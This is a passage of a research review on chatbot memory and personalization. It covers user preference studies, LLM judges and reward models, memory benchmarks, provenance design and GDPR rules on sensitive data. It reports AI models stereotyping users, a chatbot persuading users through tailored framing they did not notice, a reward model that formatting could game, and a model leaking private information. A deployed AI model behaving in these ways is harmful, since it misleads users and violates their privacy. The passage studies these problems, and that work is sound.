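| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
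| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

On average, memory gave no clear advantage under ordinary instructions, and pushing the models to use more of it made the answers less popular. Participants more often preferred GPT's and Claude's answers with memory, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by almost two to one.

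These figures describe answers that memory had changed a lot. A language model ranked each participant's 100 candidate pairs by how much memory had changed the answer, and the participant saw only the top 15. In everyday use, many pairs would differ less, so users would probably have no preference more often.

The participants' reasons for their preferences are also hard to determine. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory suggested noon, when this user is usually most productive, but the user strongly preferred the other answer, which included a run-through in the evening and a final check in the morning. The user may have liked the fuller plan rather than disliked the personal detail.

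Preferences were not very stable either. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% on pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

### Being remembered and being profiled

The comparison did not separate facts that users had supplied from guesses based on their demographic group. Interviews give some idea of how people react to each. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) generally accepted a chatbot remembering harmless information that would help with later tasks, but they did not want it to remember other things, such as their political views or home address.

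People also tolerate many inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* showed 18 ChatGPT users conclusions that a model had drawn from their own chats, and collected 215 ratings. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that users found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Users did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of these not useful for the system to know. One user called an accurate inference related to gender identity "a little bit of a violation".

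Only one of these studies, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), showed people a chatbot's live guesses about their demographic group. Its dashboard used probes on a Llama 2 model to display the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

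Nine participants found the display interesting, and five found it uncomfortable. One said that the model "puts you in, like, a box" and then talks to you in stereotypical ways. Participants could change an estimate and have the chatbot answer again, which showed them what they had missed because of the original estimate. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. When another set socio-economic status to low, the chatbot shortened a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

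But one man would have welcomed stereotypical clothing advice for his actual gender. The chatbot had taken him for a woman and kept suggesting dresses. A button to correct the guess would satisfy him, but women who got better answers when the chatbot treated them as men would still have to choose between an accurate profile and a good answer.

These studies are small, and they don't measure how much more people mind a guess based on their group than a remembered fact. People worry about what a chatbot keeps and who else might see it, but the studies suggest that a demographic guess also makes them wonder whether they are getting the same help as everyone else.

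### Effects that users miss

Users can object only to personalization they notice. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites for users who gave only a first name and an age. In a sample of the personal sites, DeepSeek listed woodworking as a skill on all 15 sites for older men and knitting or crochet on all 15 for older women. It listed neither on anyone else's site. Jiang and colleagues' principle rules this out, since the models had no evidence of anyone's hobbies.

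Users would probably spot an invented hobby, but they might not notice that GPT-4.1 wrote less styling code for older people's sites, averaging 77 lines compared with 100 for younger people's. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build sites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen reported personalization in the text, and nobody mentioned the design or the code. The researchers did not test whether these 20 sites were stereotyped. Some participants wanted ChatGPT to remember a project but not personal details, and one said, "I want it to feel like a machine".

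Users may also notice personalization without changing their opinion of the answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed the same evidence to suit their demographic and value profile.

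In one experiment, tailored arguments raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and moved rankings towards the chatbot's. Participants said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of the chatbot's correctness, trustworthiness and quality showed no detectable change. The experiment can't separate the effect of demographics from that of values, but it shows that a chatbot can affect users' decisions without a detectable change in how they rate it.

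### Predicting which answer a user will choose

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers would like a program to predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested several such programs on the 291 pairs for which participants had a strong preference. GPT-5.2, acting as an LLM judge with access to the question, the memories and both answers, predicted 58.1% of the choices. Always picking the answer without memory would have scored 55.0%. Giving the judge written criteria for good memory use raised its accuracy only to 59.6%.

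The judge picked the answer with memory more often than users did (67% of pairs, compared with 45%). Skywork, an existing reward model (a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them), predicted users' choices poorly whether or not it could see the memories. It picked the answer with memory in 81% of pairs when it could see them and in 20% when it could not.

The researchers then trained their own reward model in three steps. First, a language model looked at batches of ten comparisons, along with the users' choices, and proposed criteria that might explain them. Merging the duplicates left 12 features in the version they describe. Next, they scored each pair of answers on every feature. A program counted simple things such as headings, and a language model rated the rest, including "unwarranted personal assumptions", the degree to which an answer assumes more about the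 user than the question establishes. Finally, logistic regression learned how much weight each feature deserved:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{12}x_{12})}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the user prefers the answer with memory. Each $x$ is a feature's score, measured in standard deviations from its average, $w$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. These five features had the largest weights:

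| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| The answer with memory has more headings | +0.646 |
| The answer with memory is longer | +0.571 |
| The memories are relevant to the question | +0.386 |
| The evidence justifies the answer's personal assumptions | +0.323 |
| The answer makes unwarranted personal assumptions | −0.201 |

Suppose the model would otherwise give even odds that the user prefers the answer with memory. If that answer scores one standard deviation higher on unwarranted assumptions, the predicted chance falls to 45%. If it also scores one standard deviation higher on headings, the chance rises to 61%. A chatbot trained to maximize this score could therefore make up for an unwarranted assumption with better formatting. The researchers have not yet trained a chatbot this way.

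The relevance feature is more promising for design. The language model rates relevance from the question and the memories alone, so a chatbot could check it before writing a response.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not been trained on. It scored 62.5% with only the three memory features and 67.0% with only the other nine. However, the 55.0% baseline is easy to beat. In these 291 pairs, users mostly preferred GPT's and Claude's answers with memory and Gemini's without it, so a rule based only on which model wrote the answers, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 64%.

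There may also be more room for improvement than the researchers suggest when they compare 72.8% with the 74% of strong preferences that users repeated, because both of a user's judgments contain some noise. If each judgment matches the user's settled preference with probability $r$, two judgments agree with probability $r^2+(1-r)^2$. For this to equal 0.74, $r$ must be about 0.85, so a perfect predictor of settled preferences would match about 85% of single judgments. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 46 repeated comparisons.

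### When other people do the rating

Many evaluations rely on paid raters instead of users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about users from real conversations and had three annotators decide which ones should affect the answer to a new request. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. At GPT-5.4's measured rates, if 20 of 100 facts were relevant, the model would select about 49, of which only 16 would be relevant.

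The models also agreed with one another more than with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between models and annotators. A panel of LLM judges can therefore be nearly unanimous and still disagree with people.

The five models then wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each of these with a generic answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. This share includes ties, and the average of 3.18 was slightly in favor of personalization. All five models gave higher averages when they acted as judges:

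| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama gave by far the highest ratings but ranked the answers as well as any other judge. A developer could correct for the high ratings by subtracting a constant, but that would not improve the weak correlation with the human ratings. That correlation is weak partly because the annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. The annotators were judging what would suit a stranger, and the actual users might have chosen differently.

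The ratings were high partly because several of the open models scored answers higher for mentioning the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", even when the rest of the answer had not been adapted. The annotators were almost indifferent to such phrases, and Claude marked them down much more than the annotators did. Models that used these phrases more often in their own answers also tended to score them higher as judges, though with five models this is only suggestive.

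### Unused facts and misused ones

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 scenarios for *PERSEVALBENCH* to find out what kind of mistakes judges make. Each has a simulated conversation history, a new request, one appropriate answer and one with a planted error. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the history properly, uses too little of it, or uses something that shouldn't apply.

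In one scenario, a mother looking for a gym stresses that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, then later asks whether her daughter could use the gym's nutrition station. The faulty answer calls it "a solid option for kids" and never mentions nuts. A judge that overlooks the allergy would find nothing wrong with this answer.

On a sample of 100 scenarios, two human annotators each recognized 94% of the cases in which an answer had failed to use information. The best model with published results, Kimi K2.5, recognized 64%. Kimi did better on answers that used too much information, recognizing 70% compared with the humans' average of 56%, but it also rejected 26% of the appropriate answers, compared with 5.5% for the humans. People may not mind some of the superfluous personal details that the benchmark's rules count as errors, which would fit the indifference of Zhang and colleagues'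 annotators.

Judges often detected an error but mistook it for the opposite one. Across the full benchmark, they labelled 26.6% of the answers that had failed to use information as having used information that shouldn't apply. A developer who relied on these labels would further restrict the chatbot's use of memory, making it more likely to fail to use the allergy information.

Marking the relevant passages in the history helped the judges only slightly, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing those passages raised the judges' rate of wrongly rejecting appropriate answers from 12% to 68%, probably because correct uses of memory look made up without the passages they came from.

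Judges chose the right answer 89% of the time when they saw it beside the wrong one. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the right one a higher score in only 63% of pairs. The 89% isn't directly comparable with the 58% that GPT-5.2 achieved on real users' choices, although it also saw those answers side by side. Liu and colleagues made each pair as similar as possible apart from the planted error, while the real pairs also differed in length, layout and content, and no rule determined which answer a user ought to prefer.

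### What an LLM-graded score can show

A judge's errors distort a benchmark's scores even when they are random. If a share $q$ of a chatbot's answers are good, and the judge accepts a share $g$ of the good answers and $h$ of the bad ones, the chatbot's score is

$$\text{score}=qg+(1-q)h$$

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A chatbot with 80% good answers scores 70%, and one with 60% good answers scores 60%. The scores rank the two chatbots correctly but show a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

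A judge biased towards visible personalization can rank the worse of two chatbots higher. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of good answers from either chatbot. The first chatbot mentions the user's details constantly and gives good answers 60% of the time. The judge accepts half of its bad answers because they look personal, so the chatbot scores 68%. The second is more restrained and gives good answers 65% of the time, but the judge accepts only 30% of its bad answers, so it scores 62.5%. GPT-5.2 chose memory in 67% of pairs, while users did so in 45%, and a bias like this could produce such a reversal.

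Repeating a judgment does not remove a bias that the judges share, so the majority vote among PersonaMem-v2's three GPT-5-Chat judges corrects only random errors. The benchmark's multiple-choice version can be scored without a judge, but a language model still decided which option was right.

A benchmark's designers can measure a judge's errors by having people label a sample of the answers it graded, then reporting how many good answers the judge rejects and how many bad ones it accepts. They should count unused facts and misused facts separately, and give the judge all the evidence the chatbot had. For questions of taste, the users themselves should provide the labels.

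Automatic judges are more reliable on narrower questions, such as whether a user's remarks support a claim. MirageBench's judge and a human annotator nearly always agreed on that question. LLM-graded results about over-inference are therefore more trustworthy than those about whether users would like the answer.

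## Designing memory that keeps to the evidence

Developers can have an automatic judge check claims about a user before a chatbot saves them. They can also require a memory system to record where each claim came from, train it to write better notes, and have it skip chats that won't matter later and retire claims that no longer hold. Unlike steering, all these measures work on the stored text. Researchers have tested most of them for accuracy but hardly any for stereotyping.

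### Waiting for more evidence

A chatbot can guard against hasty inferences by waiting until several pieces of evidence agree. *PersonaMem-v3* used this approach to infer its simulated users' preferences from their social media activity. When a user liked a post or watched a video to the end, for example, GPT-5.5 proposed up to three preferences that might explain the action. A like on a video of fiery noodles could suggest a taste for spicy food, an interest in Korean cooking or a fondness for eating contests. The researchers deliberately generated too many guesses, then looked for support in the rest of the user's activity.

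Each supporting action adds 1 point if it is explicit, such as a like, save or comment, and 0.5 if it is implicit, such as lingering over a post. A guess needs a minimum score to enter the user's profile:

| Kind of preference | Points needed | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, from explicit evidence | 20 | 20 |
| Long-term, from implicit evidence | 50 | 100 |
| Short-term | 3 | 3 explicit or 6 implicit |

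Suppose a user saves 14 recipes for very hot dishes and comments on seven more. "Likes spicy food" scores 21 and can enter the profile as a long-term preference. For another user, who watches 90 videos of such dishes to the end but never reacts to any, the guess scores 45 and stays out. To enter the profile, a guess also needs an initial confidence from GPT-5.5 of at least 0.75, or 0.55 for a dislike, and contrary evidence counts against it. Scrolling past a post normally counts for nothing, because the user may have been busy.

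The researchers chose these values empirically for a dataset with more than 4,000 events per user in 30 days. A chatbot would need different ones. The email about the farewell lunch would score at most 1 point, although "as always" reveals far more than a like does. Bayes' rule shows how to compare the two. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their effects add up when the odds are written as logarithms:

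$$\log \frac{P(L\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\log\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(E_i\mid L)}{P(E_i\mid \text{not }L)}$$

Here $L$ is the preference and each $E_i$ is one piece of evidence. Suppose someone with the preference is 1.2 times as likely to give a like as someone without it, and ten times as likely to make a clear remark. It would then take about 13 likes to match one remark, since $\log 10/\log 1.2\approx 12.6$. A chatbot should therefore give a clear remark many more points than a like.

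Waiting for more evidence makes the chatbot learn more slowly, and it may never learn about tastes that a user rarely mentions. The threshold for remembering something should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so one mention of a peanut allergy should be enough.

The scoring gives no points for belonging to a group, and the original activity data included no demographic fields. But GPT-5.5 still determines which actions support which preferences. Repetition filters out random misreadings, but not one that the model makes every time. If it consistently treats liking Korean dramas as evidence of liking spicy food, a user who likes 20 dramas could end up with that food preference in their profile.

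*PersonaMem-v3* does not show how well the thresholds would prevent this in a chatbot. The researchers used them to build the benchmark's users, not to run a memory system, and did not report separate results for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences. Each user also combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, so nobody can check the profile against one real person's tastes.

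### Recording where a claim came from

A claim that passes the threshold can still mislead a model that later reads it without its source. Sun and colleagues propose giving every stored claim one of three provenance tags: stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. When the chatbot answers, it should treat inferences without a link as hypotheses.

A survey of provenance in AI agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), lists other details to record when a system writes a memory, including the time, the author, how the system transformed the evidence, its confidence and later changes. An entry for the lunch email could look like this:

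| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prefers mild food |
| Tag | Inferred with evidence |
| Source | Request to polish an email about a farewell lunch, 12 March |
| Words in the source | "I'll have the mildest dish on the menu, as always." |
| Whose preference | Probably the user's |
| Confidence | 84% |
| Later changes | None |

The 84% comes from the earlier invented figures that 40% of people like spicy food and that somebody else wrote three in ten pasted emails. A real system would have to check its confidence figures against cases where the truth is known, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

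"Always orders the mildest dish" would get the tag "stated", and "has a sensitive stomach" would get the tag "generated without evidence". Deleting generated claims from memory would still leave them in the old chats, where a later update might treat them as something the user said.

Some recent systems already store this kind of information. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall events from their own lives, keeps a pointer to the source of every record. It also measures how often the assistant is right to decline to answer, because users who rely on it to remember a conversation have no other way to check an invented detail. *Mi-Memory* (2026), which combines information from phones, cars, wearables and home devices, records the time, source and confidence of its entries.

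Tags alone do not stop stereotyping. If a user has mentioned being Korean, a model could save "likes spicy food", tag it as inferred with evidence, and link it to that remark, even though the claim is a stereotype. To follow Jiang and colleagues' principle, the system also needs a rule that a demographic attribute alone is not evidence of a preference. The link makes this rule easier to enforce because a checker can look up what the claim is based on.

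Users can also check inferences against the evidence. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, participants saw the messages that had contributed to each inference. Someone who saw "likes spicy food" next to "I'm Korean" would know that the chatbot had relied on a stereotype.

Sun and colleagues did not test their tags. Ma and colleagues ran the closest experiment, in which they labeled prejudice in remembered passages. With the LangMem memory system, a fixed instruction to ignore biased history cut the growth in unfairness by only 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3, while the best labels cut it by about 55%. The researchers found that the instruction often made models overcompensate in favor of marginalized groups, which also widened the differences in scores.

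This suggests that a model can use a specific warning attached to a memory. But the labels identified a bias, whereas a provenance tag gives only the source of a memory, and the decisions were about people other than the user. A model might also ignore a tag. Ambilduke and colleagues found that a written label for a speaker's age group made models stereotype much more than the voice alone did, so storing "probably elderly, 60% confidence" could still do harm.

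The extra fields also take up space. If a bare claim takes 10 tokens and a fully tagged one takes 60, a memory of 2,048 tokens can hold about 200 bare claims but only 34 tagged ones. The software could keep the full record elsewhere and give the model only the claim and its tag, fetching the user's words when they might change the answer.

### Training a model to write its own memory

Developers can also train a model to decide what to write to memory. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the running summary described earlier, $M_i=f_\theta(C_i,M_{i-1})$. Each chunk had up to 5,000 tokens, and the memory could not exceed 2,048 tokens. They intended the training to help the model keep the details that later questions would need.

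After some ordinary training on example answers, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model made eight attempts at each task, and only the final answer earned a reward. In the usual form of this method, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the eight attempts, and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If three attempts earn 1 and five earn 0, the successful ones score about +1.29 and the others −0.77. Every memory update in an attempt receives that attempt's score.

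Four-fifths of the training questions were multiple choice. The rest were open-ended, and GPT-5-Chat judged the answers. A version trained only on multiple choice did 13.1% worse on open-ended questions than one trained on both types.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to reason over the full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
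| Qwen3-4B trained to write a memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement over GPT-5-Chat seems to come from training on this kind of question, since the small model also did well when it read the full history. Memory added 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.7 on open-ended ones. To write the memory, the model reads about 48,000 tokens over eight updates, including the history and earlier versions of the memory. It then reads about 2,000 tokens of memory for each answer instead of 32,000 tokens of history, so it reads less in total from the second question on. The developer also has to pay for the training, which Jiang and colleagues ran on powerful graphics processors.

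Because this reward depends only on the answer, it may teach a model to apply stereotypes more skillfully instead of using evidence. The memory "prefers mild food" gets the same reward whether the model took it from the email or guessed it from the user's background. An invented detail in a successful memory also gets the same credit as the detail that helped.

The dataset offers some protection because it includes anti-stereotypical preferences, on which a model that always followed the stereotype would lose rewards. How much this helps depends on the balance of the questions. If only half the preferences fit a stereotype, always guessing it can succeed at most half the time. If 80% fit, it can succeed 80% of the time, and the model has much less to gain from reading the evidence. Filtering out questions that can be answered without the history should also help, though the filter may have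 missed some.

The published scores do not show whether training narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical questions, because Jiang and colleagues report results by type of preference only for the OpenAI models. If a test had equal numbers of both types, an overall score of 55% could mean 55% on each, or 75% on the stereotypical questions and 35% on the anti-stereotypical ones.

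A developer could reward evidence directly by subtracting a penalty for unsupported claims:

$$r=c-\lambda u$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $u$ is the share of claims in the memory that the chats do not support, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$, a correct answer from a memory with a fifth of its claims unsupported would receive a reward of 0.9. Judging every memory would make training more expensive, and too large a penalty would teach the model to save almost nothing.

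Repeated rewriting causes another problem, because it loses the user's own words. *PersonaMem-v3* tested memories that GPT-5.5 updated without special training. At each update, the model dropped or rephrased about 14.4% of the lines. If this happened to lines at random, only about 29% would survive eight updates word for word. The meaning lasted better, and more space helped:

| Maximum size of the memory | Lines at the end | Facts that survived in some form |
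|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 35 | 63.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 66 | 83.1% |
| 8,192 tokens | 102 | 90.8% |

Keeping more facts improved the answers only modestly. A fact that is kept may still be distorted, as when "the mildest dish, as always" becomes "cannot tolerate spice". Links to the original messages would let the system check for such distortions even after many updates.

### Choosing which chats to keep

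When space is limited, notes from passing requests can push out information the user will need. People also differ in what they need a chatbot to remember. Someone using it for a long cooking project may need it to remember details about recipes but not an occasional travel question, while the reverse may be true for someone planning a honeymoon over several months. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could learn these differences and save information only from chats that belong to long-term projects.

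The benchmark has 20 simulated users, with an average of 54 chats each over 15 to 20 months. After each chat, a model decides whether the chat is part of a long-term project. If not, the memory system skips it. The researchers compared three ways of making this decision: using the current chat alone, adding short summaries of recent chats, and keeping a running list of the user's projects.

| Model and information used | F1 | Project chats wrongly skipped | One-off chats wrongly stored |
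|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, current chat | 0.660 | 45.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, recent summaries | 0.434 | 71.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, list of projects | 0.844 | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, current chat | 0.733 | 30.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, recent summaries | 0.751 | 28.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, list of projects | 0.795 | 1.8% | 65.2% |

The list of projects gave the best overall results, but GPT-5 mini achieved its score partly by storing nearly everything. The list also made the system slow to detect change. When a long-term project ended and the user went back to asking occasional questions on the same topic, the system kept assigning those questions to the old project. Judging each chat alone avoided this mistake.

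With perfect decisions about what to skip, memory systems kept more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly, especially when they could hold only 100 or 200 entries. The benefit nearly disappeared with real decisions. The list of projects was only slightly better than saving from every chat, and the other two methods were worse. A developer would pay for an extra model call after each chat and get little improvement.

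Skipping whole chats also conflicts with what Jiang and colleagues say about how users reveal their preferences. The lunch email is a one-off request, so a system that met this standard perfectly would skip it and never learn about the mild dish. It could miss a peanut allergy in the same way. The benchmark does not penalize such losses because its one-off chats are designed to contain nothing the system should remember. A safer version would check these chats for lasting facts and skip only the details of the task.

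The benchmark could also reward stereotypes. Claude Haiku 4.5 inferred from each persona's lifestyle and goals which topics that person would need the chatbot to remember. Two OpenAI models then checked these profiles, and the researchers removed any topic that either model flagged as implausible. If either model flagged a retired mechanic's long-term embroidery project, the benchmark would not include it. The tested methods used the chats, not these profiles, to decide what to remember, but the benchmark still cannot show how well those methods serve people with unexpected interests.

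### Noticing that a memory no longer holds

A claim can be accurate and well supported when a chatbot saves it, then become false without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice about gear. Months later, they mention breaking a leg playing basketball. A chatbot that then suggests cycling to work has remembered the old fact but missed that the injury probably makes it out of date.

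The benchmark contains 400 such changes. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has a knock-on effect, like the broken leg. The researchers asked three questions about each change. CUPMem is their own prototype, running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Question | GPT-4o-mini alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
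|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 19.8% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you make a bike maintenance plan? | 0.0% | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 6.3% | 63.0% | 37.5% |
| Average | 8.7% | 55.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini did best of the nine models tested without a memory system, but it usually accepted a question's assumption that the old fact was still true. Its accuracy on the direct question fell from 92% to 69% for knock-on effects.

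Existing memory systems scored between 5.1% and 17.8% on average. LightMem, the best of them, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99% of those cases wrongly. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old entry, but marked only 3.3% of these entries for updating. It therefore kept both versions, and the answering model had to resolve the conflict.

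CUPMem resolves the conflict when it saves the new remark. It looks for old entries that the remark might affect, including entries on related topics, and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as out of date or unknown. After the broken leg, for example, it could mark the user's way of getting to work as unknown. When it answers, it relies only on entries still active and treats the rest as history.

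The CUPMem prototype was much better at rejecting false assumptions, but it scored well below Gemini on the ordinary request for a commute plan. Part of this difference may be because CUPMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and it can track only the kinds of facts its developers listed in advance.

Expired interests are a simpler case. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, in 25.7% of its answers when it used a written profile and in 51.4% when it used Mem0. Putting an expiry date on short-term entries would prevent some of these mistakes with little effort.

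Revising a memory requires inference, so it can introduce the same errors as writing one. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who lived in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot and says the dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A chatbot that changed their home address on this evidence would be inferring too much.

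Stereotypes can also affect whether a model infers that a new remark makes an old note outdated. If a user mentions having a baby, a model might treat an old note about frequent business trips as outdated, and it might do so more readily for a woman than for a man. *STALE* doesn't test for this, but a researcher could by giving a system the same old note and new remark for users who differ only in gender, then comparing how often it treats the note as outdated.

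The writer of the lunch email might later ask for the hottest curry the chatbot can suggest. Their taste may have changed, or they may be cooking for a friend. The chatbot should suggest a hot curry, but one request isn't enough to replace "prefers mild food" with "likes spicy food". The chatbot could mark the old note as uncertain and, the next time the user wants a dinner recipe, ask how hot they would like it.

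## Sensitive facts, deletion and the law

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have bipolar disorder and dread another week without sleep. The chatbot saves the diagnosis with a link to the user's own words. A month later, the user asks for help with a cover letter, and their employment history has a seven-month gap. The diagnosis is accurate and well supported, and it would explain the gap, but few people would want the letter to mention it.

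### From a late-night chat to a cover letter

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what would go wrong. On this theory, privacy does not mean secrecy. People share information in settings such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. Information carries those norms with it, and a transfer that breaks them violates privacy even if every word is true. Nissenbaum describes a transfer by five features:

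| Feature | Late-night chat | Cover letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The user, in the chatbot's words |
| Recipient | The chatbot | An employer |
| Kind of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms of sharing | In confidence, to get support | To compete for a job |

The information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. If relevance were the only test, the diagnosis would be allowed, because a helper who knew about it could explain the gap more fully.

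The chatbot could also act on the diagnosis without mentioning it, for example by suggesting less demanding jobs. The diagnosis is a fact, but the assumption about what people with bipolar disorder can manage is a stereotype, and the user could not object to it because it would be hidden. Using a remembered fact silently is considerate when it means less chilli in a curry, but here the chatbot would do better to ask whether the letter should explain the gap, a question it could ask anyone.

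Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. Patients know roughly what a doctor may pass on, but a chatbot's user types medical worries, recipes and job applications into the same box. If a user who has mentioned a diagnosis later asks which painkillers are safe with their medication, they would probably want the chatbot to remember it, because both conversations are about their health. Models do not reliably distinguish welcome transfers between chats from unwelcome ones. In the *PersonaMem-v3* tests, one model revealed private information in more than a third of its answers on the task about sensitive events.

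Users can set some of these boundaries themselves. In some workspaces, OpenAI offers project-only memory, which lets chats in a project refer to one another but not to chats outside it. Outside chats cannot refer to them either. This would keep the late-night conversation out of the cover letter, but only if the user had thought to use it before starting that conversation.

### Special categories of data

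The EU's GDPR protects certain kinds of information whatever the setting. Article 9(1) normally bars organizations from processing data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes both storing and using information. Article 9(2) lists the exceptions, such as explicit consent.

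These rules divide up a chatbot's memory differently from Jiang and colleagues' principle:

| Possible note | Under the principle | Under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Has bipolar disorder", which the user said | Keep | Needs an exception |
| "Is Korean", guessed from a surname | Leave out | Needs an exception |
| "Likes knitting", guessed because the user is an older woman | Leave out | Probably not covered |
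| "Prefers mild food", from the lunch email | Keep | Probably not covered |

Article 9 does not list age, gender or social class, so it does little about many of the stereotypes that researchers have measured. But it restricts some of the facts for which a chatbot could have the strongest evidence, including the peanut allergy, which is the most important for it to remember.

In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how far the list extends to information that reveals a trait only indirectly. The case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where heads of publicly funded establishments had to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

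The judges concluded that Article 9 protects data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly. The wording gave them some reason to exclude such data, because it refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The judges rejected this distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive information stronger protection.

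Their formal answer concerned publication on an official website, whereas normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot's memory. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU (2023) applied Article 9 to data that a company collects for its own use. A social network that records its users' visits to other websites and links them to their accounts is processing special-category data if this can reveal a sensitive trait, whether the user's or somebody else's. So if a user pastes in a colleague's email about chemotherapy, the colleague's health information is protected too, and the user cannot consent on the colleague's behalf.

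### When the guess is wrong

A false inference can also fall under Article 9. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data under the CJEU's Spotlight*, the Meta ruling applies whether or not the company meant to collect sensitive data and whether or not the information is correct. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of October 2024, the Court took the same approach to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. An order counted as health data because the customer was probably buying for themselves, even though they might have been buying for someone else.

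This makes sense if the law is meant to protect people from the consequences of being classified. A man can lose his job because his employer thinks he is gay, whether or not he is. If a chatbot saves "probably gay" about a straight user, the note is still about sexual orientation, even though it is wrong and hedged. Adding a provenance tag would be more honest, but on Baker McKenzie's reading, Article 9 would still cover the note.

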